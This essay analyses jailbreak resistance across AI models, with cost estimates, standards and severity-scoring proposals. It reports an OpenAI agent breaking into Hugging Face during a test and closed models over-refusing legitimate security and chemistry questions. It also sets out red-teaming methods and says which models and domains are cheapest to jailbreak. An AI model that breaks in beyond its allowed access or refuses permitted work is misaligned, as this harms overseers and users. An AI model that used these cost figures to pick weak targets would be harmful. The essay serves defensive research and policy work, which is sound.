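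The list of restricted topics is another single point of failure. If a developer trains every filter from the same list and the list omits a dangerous technique, all the filters will probably let through requests about that technique. Adding another filter trained from that list won't help. Someone has to notice the omission and correct the list, preferably someone who didn't write it.

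## Does hardening one model help while others stay weak?

A developer whose layered defenses work has still protected only its own model, and someone who wants help with a weapon has no reason to care which company's model provides it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes what follows a refusal as a race, in which the attacker will probably try several models until they give up, alert a security team, or find a model weak enough to break.

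In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave cites Cambridge University research finding that members of the terrorist group Boko Haram have used language models to troubleshoot explosives and that the group trains its cells in jailbreaking. A group this organized could presumably also teach its members to switch models.

How much help an attacker gets by switching models depends on how capable the easier targets are. Suppose, with invented scores, that a jailbroken model A gives 100 units of help with some attack, model B gives 95, and model C, which anyone can download, gives 85. If only A's developer makes its model too hard to break, attackers turn to B and lose 5 units. If only B's developer does so, they use A and lose nothing. If both do, attackers have to use C and lose 15 units, three times as much as when only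 A is hardened, but neither developer can do anything about C.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. All four models are closed, meaning users can reach them only through a service the company controls.

The researchers combined their 67 techniques into 1,500 static attacks. A program randomly picked the combinations for 1,000 of these, and one experienced tester picked the other 500. Each attack used one of 23 core techniques to carry the harmful request, usually with other techniques that made the request more persuasive or harder to recognize.

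The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical details with little innocent use, and half explicitly stated a harmful aim. Trying every attack on every request would have taken more than two million exchanges, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more. They then tried the attacks that passed this second round on all 72. An attack had to work on three quarters of the 72 to count as a universal jailbreak.

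| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimate above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimate above $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, compared with about 6% of the random attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also withstood every attack.

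The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the researchers' spending by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 may be variants of the same idea. A second estimate therefore models an attacker who tests each candidate on eight requests, checks the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first success. It also corrects for near-duplicates. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, the simple average is $24 and the second estimate is $206, and almost anyone could afford either amount.

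The $14,000 figure is a lower bound inferred from a search of 1,000 random attacks that found no jailbreak. If one attack in 333 worked, a search of that size would still find none about 5% of the time, and $14,000 is roughly what an attacker would pay to find a jailbreak that rare. A longer search that also found nothing would have produced a higher bound, so the figure depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the models.

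### Protection in one domain

Timm and colleagues also sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded what share the companies' systems blocked before the model wrote anything. The table shows this share, averaged over the two kinds of request, beside the second estimate of the cost of a universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost |
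|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
| Biological | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

Both companies had evidently learned to protect against biological misuse but had not extended that protection to the other domains. The expert attacks included 10 universal biology jailbreaks for the previous version, Grok 4.3, and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the expert attacks produced about as many universal jailbreaks as before or more, and random search found more in total. SpaceXAI may well have been right to fix biology first, since a biological weapon could do the most harm, but the new version was no better protected against someone who wants to build a bomb.

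Gleave says biology is ahead partly because companies started there, since their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year to get ready for a product. Dangerous questions are also easier to identify in biology. In chemistry, international treaties publish the names of the weapons, while the sensitive part, manufacturing, overlaps with ordinary industry.

Blocking plain requests isn't enough. Grok 4.5 blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was still its cheapest domain to jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only about 1% of these requests at the same stage and had no universal jailbreaks, so its protection must have come from the model's own refusals or from later checks.

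Timm and colleagues also ranked the ten combinations of domain and weak model by how often random attacks worked, and again by how often expert attacks worked. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. They conclude that the expert made attacks stronger at points that were already weak and didn't uncover different weaknesses. A developer could therefore find its worst domains by random search and start repairs there. The search on Grok 4.5 cost only about $3,700 in total, judging by the average.

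This is decent evidence for fixing known weak points first in a poorly defended model, but the expert and the program were likely to agree because the expert chose from the same 67 techniques and didn't tailor the attacks to any model or domain. Someone free to invent a new technique might have found weaknesses elsewhere. The correlation also covers only Grok and Gemini, so Anthropic and OpenAI can't use it to predict where an expert would eventually break their models' defenses.

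### Limits of the comparison

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of the expense, although they expect these to work better against the strongest models. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in GPT-5.6, some within hours, so a skilled attacker would not have to pay $14,000. The estimates also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they include the companies' usage charges but not the attacker's time. The tests covered only chat, without the tools an agent can use.

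The grading may have missed some jailbreaks. Three automated graders had to agree that an answer was harmful. Compared with human judgments of 600 answers, they wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. In biology they missed a third. If that rate held for every biology jailbreak, one that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% and wouldn't count as universal. The graders did find ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, so the miss rate must vary between jailbreaks, but biology may be somewhat less secure than it looks. The zeros for Claude and GPT are more reliable, because people who read 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found no successful jailbreaks.

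The study didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. According to Gleave, jailbreaks in one experiment cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but researchers at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer models. Developers therefore can't rely on jailbroken models giving wrong answers.

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, and the gap between them may have changed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company that runs jailbreaking competitions, puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with a chemical weapon at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%. At the chemical weapon rates, an attacker making fifty independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and 95% against Neon. These attempts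 aren't universal jailbreaks, so the figures can't show whether Google has caught up since July.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer publishes. People can run it on their own computers without the developer's filters and train it further to remove its refusals.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China. It refused every harmful request in their set when asked directly, but three simple jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. One of them, a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes to use. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The researchers used DeepSeek's own service, where the company could still add filters, but it cannot add them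 to copies people have already downloaded.

DeepSeek is typical of leading open-weight models. FAR.AI tests all of them and has never needed more than a few hours to break one, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Refusal training therefore does very little to stop a determined user from misusing these models, so the danger they pose depends mostly on their capabilities.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from 2 to 10 months. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at 4 months on an index that combines many tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, puts it at 2 to 3.5 months, down from nearly 10 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public rankings may therefore understate the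 lag.

Open-weight models can do serious work even at the shorter lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

Removing dangerous material from the training data may protect an open-weight model better, because the user then has to supply the missing knowledge. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to see what a malicious user could achieve. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. This is reassuring only if attackers could already get dangerous help from o3 despite its safeguards. Otherwise, a weaker model without safeguards could still have given them something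 new.

Gleave says filtering hasn't become standard because developers don't want to interfere with their most expensive stage of training. Smaller tests are affordable. Gleave estimates that FAR.AI could train a near-copy of one small model for about $100,000 and a 120-billion-parameter model for about $2 million.

### When hardening buys time

Hardening a closed model can delay an attacker even if an open-weight model will eventually catch up. Suppose the best closed model becomes able to give serious help with an attack in January, a rival closed model in February, and an open-weight model in May. Attackers have to wait one month if only the best model is hard to break, and four months if the rival is too.

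The value of four months depends on what other people do with them. A browser company that updates its users within weeks can use the time to find and fix flaws, but Gleave says some hospitals take over a year to install updates, so the fixes would reach them too late. Biological threats are harder still because nobody can issue an update that makes people resistant to a virus. The time helps there only if governments use it for measures such as vaccines or controls on laboratory supplies.

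The delay also recurs with each new capability, so a company that protects its best model well can keep attackers a few months behind for as long as it stays ahead and its rivals protect their models too. People who only copy jailbreaks from forums may give up long before they learn to run an open-weight model.

For biology, open-weight models may already have been the easiest target by July 2026, because random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four closed models. For explosives and cyberattacks, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could still be jailbroken very cheaply. Strengthening them would probably have protected the public more than making Claude even harder to jailbreak.

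### The case for a shared minimum

The companies with the weakest models may have little reason to harden them. In his 2004 paper on system reliability, Varian assumes that people weigh the cost of their effort against their own benefit and ignore the benefit to others. When reliability depends on everyone's total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. When it depends on the lowest effort, the weakest-link case, the person with the least to gain sets the level for everyone. If A's developer would pay for ten units of protection and B's for only four, both stop at four, because A's developer would gain nothing from the other six.

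Anthropic and OpenAI haven't lowered their safeguards to match the weakest company, so AI isn't a pure weakest-link case. A developer whose own model helps with an attack can face lawsuits and lose its reputation, whatever its rivals do. But safeguards annoy customers. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, the service classified the question as biology and switched to another model. The company loses money if the customer leaves, while most of the benefit of stopping a weapon goes to people who aren't customers.

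The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) concluded that voluntary pledges weren't enough because, without regulation holding every company to the same minimum, a few had chosen to tighten their controls while the rest had skipped basic precautions. Competition can also limit what careful companies do. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* argues that even a safety-focused company shouldn't unilaterally adopt the strictest protection against model theft, partly because less safe rivals put it under time pressure.

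Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, simulated a legal minimum for security spending, starting with 5,000 companies and 50 ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Each company chooses whatever minimizes its own expected loss. A company that spends 1% of its wealth on security each round stops 28% of attacks, and further spending has diminishing returns.

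With no minimum, the companies lost everything in all 100 runs. The gangs robbed weakly defended companies early on and used the money to attack stronger ones. A 1% minimum didn't save the companies. They eventually stopped more than 70% of attacks, but the gangs survived on small, weak targets, and the companies kept spending on security until they had nothing left. With a 2% minimum, the companies reached that level of defense within about ten rounds, before the gangs grew rich. The gangs could no longer afford to attack, and the companies spent less on security in total than under the 1% rule.

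This mechanism fits only some misuse of AI. A fraud gang can reinvest what it earns with a weak model, but someone planning a single chemical attack doesn't get richer by practising. The result also depends on the economy not growing. When the researchers let companies' wealth grow by at least 1% per round, the companies outgrew their losses with almost no security. The simulation therefore can't be used to work out how much AI developers should spend on security, but it shows that a minimum level of security can be too low to deter attackers, so that everyone pays for it and the attacks continue.

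FAR.AI's Minimal Standard sets a minimum for results, not spending. To meet version 1.0, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from the techniques it lists can reliably get a model to give working help in the five domains it covers. Developers can meet the standard with published defences that several competitors already use, including filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning. Governments could require it when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models to test most closely.

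A common test could also settle disagreements that companies' own policies leave open. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies share a structure, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities and protections that apply as models approach them. But developers disagree about what is urgent. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reports a universal jailbreak it considers severe, one developer may treat it as a top priority while another replies that it isn't on the company's roadmap.

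### Objections to a minimum

A developer could pass the test without making its model much safer, because a model trained to refuse these 67 techniques may still fail against others, as many defences have under adaptive attack. FAR.AI has held some attacks back and plans to update the standard. Adding adaptive attacks would help more, although results would then depend on the testers' skill and budget.

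The easiest way for a model to pass the standard is to refuse too much. The standard measures only resistance to jailbreaks, so a model that refused all chemistry questions would score very well in chemistry. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones under common attacks. A minimum standard would need a similar check to avoid rewarding models that refuse harmless questions from students and researchers.

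Over-refusal is especially harmful in computer security, where defenders and attackers make similar requests. After an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, investigators at OpenAI had to use an open-weight model because the closed models refused to help analyse the attack. A strict minimum standard for safeguards against cyberattacks could push more defenders, as well as attackers, to open-weight models. Giving security staff access after verifying who they are would reduce this problem, but would require someone to run the checks.

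Passing once may not mean much either, because companies change their safeguards after release, so regulators would have to keep testing. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models from ten developers with 542 biology prompts. Over about a month, most scores stayed steady, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That change made the model more useful, but a model could just as quietly become less useful or change how often it refuses dangerous prompts.

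The most serious objection concerns models the minimum doesn't cover. Gleave expects that if every US developer adopted the best safeguards now in use on closed models, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. FAR.AI left these models out of its first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them. Users can switch off an open-weight model's filters, so the standard would have to cover what developers put into a model and which models they release. Gleave thinks China and the US could agree on common safety standards and enforce them through access to each other's markets. But even companies in one country find it hard to cooperate. At a FAR.AI workshop, developers resisted a proposal merely to tell one another before training models whose reasoning people can't read, because they feared giving away trade secrets.

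## Which weaknesses should be fixed first?

When two developers disagree about whether the same jailbreak is urgent, one may be judging how easy it is to use and the other what it unlocks. Risk analysts usually combine the two in an estimate of expected harm:

expected harm = probability of use × damage if used

Ease of attack still matters, because people are more likely to use an easy jailbreak, but it doesn't by itself determine which weaknesses to fix first. Suppose a developer knows of three jailbreaks and makes these hypothetical estimates for the coming year.

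| What the jailbreak unlocks | Attack cost | Chance of harmful use | Damage if used | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | $10 | 95% | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Help with fraud | $500 | 40% | $2 million | $800,000 |
| Help with a weapon | $20,000 | 0.1% | $5 billion | $5 million |

The weapon jailbreak should be fixed first, even though there is a 99.9% chance that nobody uses it this year. Somebody will almost certainly use the jailbreak for abusive messages, which is the weakest point, but it should be fixed last.

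The weapon's place at the top depends on its estimated probability, the least certain number in the table. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm falls to $500,000 and fraud comes first. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such a rare event to within a factor of ten. The ranking is still useful where the gaps are larger, since the developer would have to be wrong by a factor of more than fifty for abusive messages to rank above the weapon.

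Repair costs can change the order again. Suppose it costs $50,000 to close the first jailbreak, $100,000 to close the second and $1 million to close the third. Each dollar spent then prevents $1.90 of expected harm from abusive messages, $8 from fraud and $5 from the weapon, so the fraud jailbreak now ranks first.

Suppose the fraud and weapon jailbreaks belong to the same attack family, and a repair costing $800,000 would stop both. That repair prevents $7.25 of harm per dollar, slightly less than the fraud repair alone. A developer with $800,000 that worked down the list would fix fraud first and then be unable to afford either of the expensive repairs. It would also fix the abusive-messages weakness, preventing $895,000 of harm in total. Spending the whole budget on the joint repair would prevent $5.8 million. When a few repairs take up most of the budget, it is better to compare the sets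 of repairs it could cover than to rank repairs one by one.

These sums also assume that attackers can't get the same help by another route. Where they can, the levelling rule still applies.

### How software security ranks flaws

Software companies have long had more flaws than they could fix at once. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The basic score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much information or service the attack could compromise, but not how likely an attack is.

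The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses records of past attacks to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A simpler method is to list the flaws that attackers have already used. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps such a list and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix the flaws on it.

Good ranking could save most of the work of fixing security flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) cites figures from the security company VulnCheck. More than 100,000 new flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, and attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, which would be about 1,400 of them. Someone who fixed flaws at random would fix about 70 unexploited flaws for each exploited one, while a perfect ranking would avoid 98.6% of the work.

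Real rankings are less accurate. Suppose one picks out 5,000 of the 100,000 flaws, and these include 80% of the exploited ones. A company whose software contains 1% of all the flaws would have 1,000 of them, 14 of which attackers use. If it fixed the 50 that the ranking picks out, it would close about 11 of the 14. That is a good result for 5% of the work, but attackers could still get in through the other three.

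The number of recorded flaws more than doubled in a year, so if the share exploited stayed at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws more than doubled too. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise in recorded flaws to AI.

A count of exploited flaws leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed, and a spy agency that uses a flaw against a handful of targets has good reason to keep those attacks hidden. A flaw also gets listed only after someone has been attacked through it. Attackers can read the lists too, and if most defenders stop fixing flaws at the same cut-off, attackers have more reason to use the ones just below it.

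An equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks would be hard to build. A developer can see from its logs how often people try a known jailbreak, but usually not what they do with the answers. Those logs might be enough to predict fraud or spam. They would be little help with biological weapons, because a developer hopes never to have any successful attacks to learn from.

### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and a leading AI model stayed offline for almost three weeks.

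Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep everyone else from using those abilities.

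Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of their report, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

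*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, gives more of the government's side. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and it acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and take the model offline. CNAS also notes that, by Anthropic's account, UK AISI had jailbroken single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended the attack to longer agent tasks within days. Officials therefore had some reason to doubt the safeguards.

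The government also had to decide before anyone had finished testing. Suppose three weeks without the models cost users $100 million, and public access to Mythos-level hacking would do $10 billion of damage. Suspension would be worthwhile if it removed at least a 1% chance of that damage. The government didn't need to think a disaster was likely, but it did need some reason to think the jailbreak gave access to hacking at that level.

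On June 12, Anthropic called the reported weakness in Fable 5 a potential narrow jailbreak and said it had received only "verbal evidence". It then spent two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and the government. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model. If an attacker could get the same help from any of these models, blocking it in Fable 5 would prevent very little harm.

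This is strong evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the method. A method that gets a model to find ordinary flaws might also get it to find harder ones that weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also doesn't say how much guidance it gave the weaker models, which would have had an easier task if they knew where to look.

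Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities. Passing the request on makes sense if the aim is to withhold only what Fable 5 alone can do, but it also suggests that the fix took little away from attackers.

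The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and report malicious activity. Because the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had changed the filter and made these promises, its decision doesn't show which side had judged the original jailbreak correctly.

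Part of the disagreement came from where Anthropic had set its filters. It deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter gets only low-risk help. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says Amazon's method got into the margin but no further. A wide margin will produce more such reports, because people can "jailbreak" the model into doing things its developer never considered dangerous.

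### Scoring a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed scale for comparing their judgements. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes this as AI companies reaching a conclusion that software security teams reached years earlier. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating. Ferreira lists its axes as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's more detailed draft.

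| Axis in Anthropic's draft | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | Greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

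The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were four times as serious, one critical jailbreak would be as serious as 64 rated low, and a developer that measured its progress by the number of jailbreaks it had closed could badly misjudge it.

Adding scores is consistent with the expected-harm formula, which multiplies quantities, if each extra point stands for multiplying by a fixed amount. For example, 100 has two zeros, 1,000 has three, and their product has five. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at level 0, however easy or famous the jailbreak is, just as multiplying by zero gives zero. If Anthropic was right about Amazon's method, that method would score at or near the bottom.

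The assessor can raise the resulting level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others. These exceptions are sensible because a narrow, unreliable method could still reveal a critical flaw in widely used software. However, the points are based on judgement rather than data on actual misuse, so two assessors could easily differ by a level.

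CNAS proposes four slightly different axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. Anthropic's draft doesn't score depth separately, though it matters a great deal for cyberattacks, where an agent may need to work for hours. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring the user's request separately from the model's response, so that a mild request that gets working attack code would rank above an alarming one that gets a useless answer.

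Developers should also use a severity score to decide how quickly to act. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. CNAS lists a wider range of responses, from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or withdrawing the model. The government could also help protect likely targets, which would work against attackers using any model.

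Under Anthropic's proposal, the developer would still assess its own product. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee any action. CNAS would instead have two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. In the Fable 5 case, that would have provided the comparison with weaker models without relying on Anthropic to run it.

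### Measuring against what attackers already have

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in very widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model's output would be the same, because attackers can now find the flaw with any scanner.

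So a developer has to rescore a jailbreak over time. The score falls as other tools gain the same capabilities, but it can rise if the method still works on the developer's next, more capable model. A jailbreak that unlocks nothing useful today might be worth fixing before that model comes out.

Measuring against other models also gives companies a reason to leave shared weaknesses open. Suppose two companies' models are equally capable and the same jailbreak works on both. Each company can correctly say that the jailbreak on its model adds nothing to what the other model provides, rate the added risk as zero and leave it unfixed. If both fixed it, attackers would lose the capabilities it gives them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

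0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an almost opposite score, which rises with the number of models and companies a technique affects, because a technique that breaks ten models is more dangerous than one that breaks a single model. Anthropic's measure is better for a company deciding alone what to fix, since it more closely tracks how much harm that company's repair would prevent, but 0DIN's is probably better for a government or industry body that could get every company to act.

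Open-weight models, which anyone can download, complicate the comparison further. Oathout and colleagues tried 1,849 cyber misuse prompts and got a forbidden answer from the leading open-weight model 44% of the time, compared with under 16% for every closed frontier model and under 1% for the best two. A closed model's developer could cite the 44% to argue that many of its own jailbreaks add little risk. That argument holds only if the open-weight model's answers are as useful to an attacker as the closed model's, which a count of forbidden answers doesn't measure.

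### Concentrating on the gravest misuse

Developers decide which kinds of harm to guard against most heavily before they score individual jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), all its members include cyberattacks in their safety frameworks and start from the most severe outcomes when deciding which threats to prepare for.

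As the expected-harm table shows, an attack that could do thousands of times as much damage as another can dominate the ranking even if it is very unlikely. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that developers and government testing institutes now consider a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack a credible concern. Concentrating safeguards on the most damaging attacks also inconveniences fewer customers, since a pathogen filter mostly affects biologists while strict filters on every subject would affect everyone.

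Critics object that the areas outside the list will become the next weak point. Those areas are weaker, as shown by the gap in *State of Jailbreaks* between UK AISI's times for biological misuse and for other harmful content. But the gap reflects where developers put their effort and doesn't show that attackers have moved, since someone who wanted to make a pathogen won't necessarily take up fraud instead.

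Even if every attacker switched to another method, concentrating effort on one weakness could be worthwhile. Suppose an attacker who would have done $5 billion of damage with a biological weapon uses explosives instead and does $50 million. Displacement is 100% when measured by the number of attacks, but the damage has fallen by 99%.

The objection is much stronger for harms that build up from many small cases. If scammers use a model to take $1,000 each from a million people, the total is $1 billion, as much as the expected harm from a 20% chance of a $5 billion attack. A developer that starts from the worst single event could overlook this, because no single scam looks serious. Anthropic's cyber filters don't cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or something similar, though the company uses separate filters for some of the excluded subjects.

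Priorities can also go out of date. Developers built up their protection against biological misuse first, but a cyber jailbreak led the government to restrict Fable 5. In the month before that model's launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. That may well have been the right decision, but it took those people away from other work.

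The written frameworks give limited assurance that developers would notice a new priority in time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria, including how well each company identifies risks. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. METR notes that Cohere's framework also covers risks that are not catastrophic, so a wider scope does not guarantee firmer commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks published since then sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

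Checking a neglected area costs much less than protecting it. FAR.AI's random search covered five domains on one model for a few thousand dollars, and a developer could run a similar search on fraud, harassment or any other subject outside its main list with each new release. The results would show how easily people could misuse the model in those areas. The developer would still have to estimate the damage from police reports, victims' complaints and its own records of misuse.
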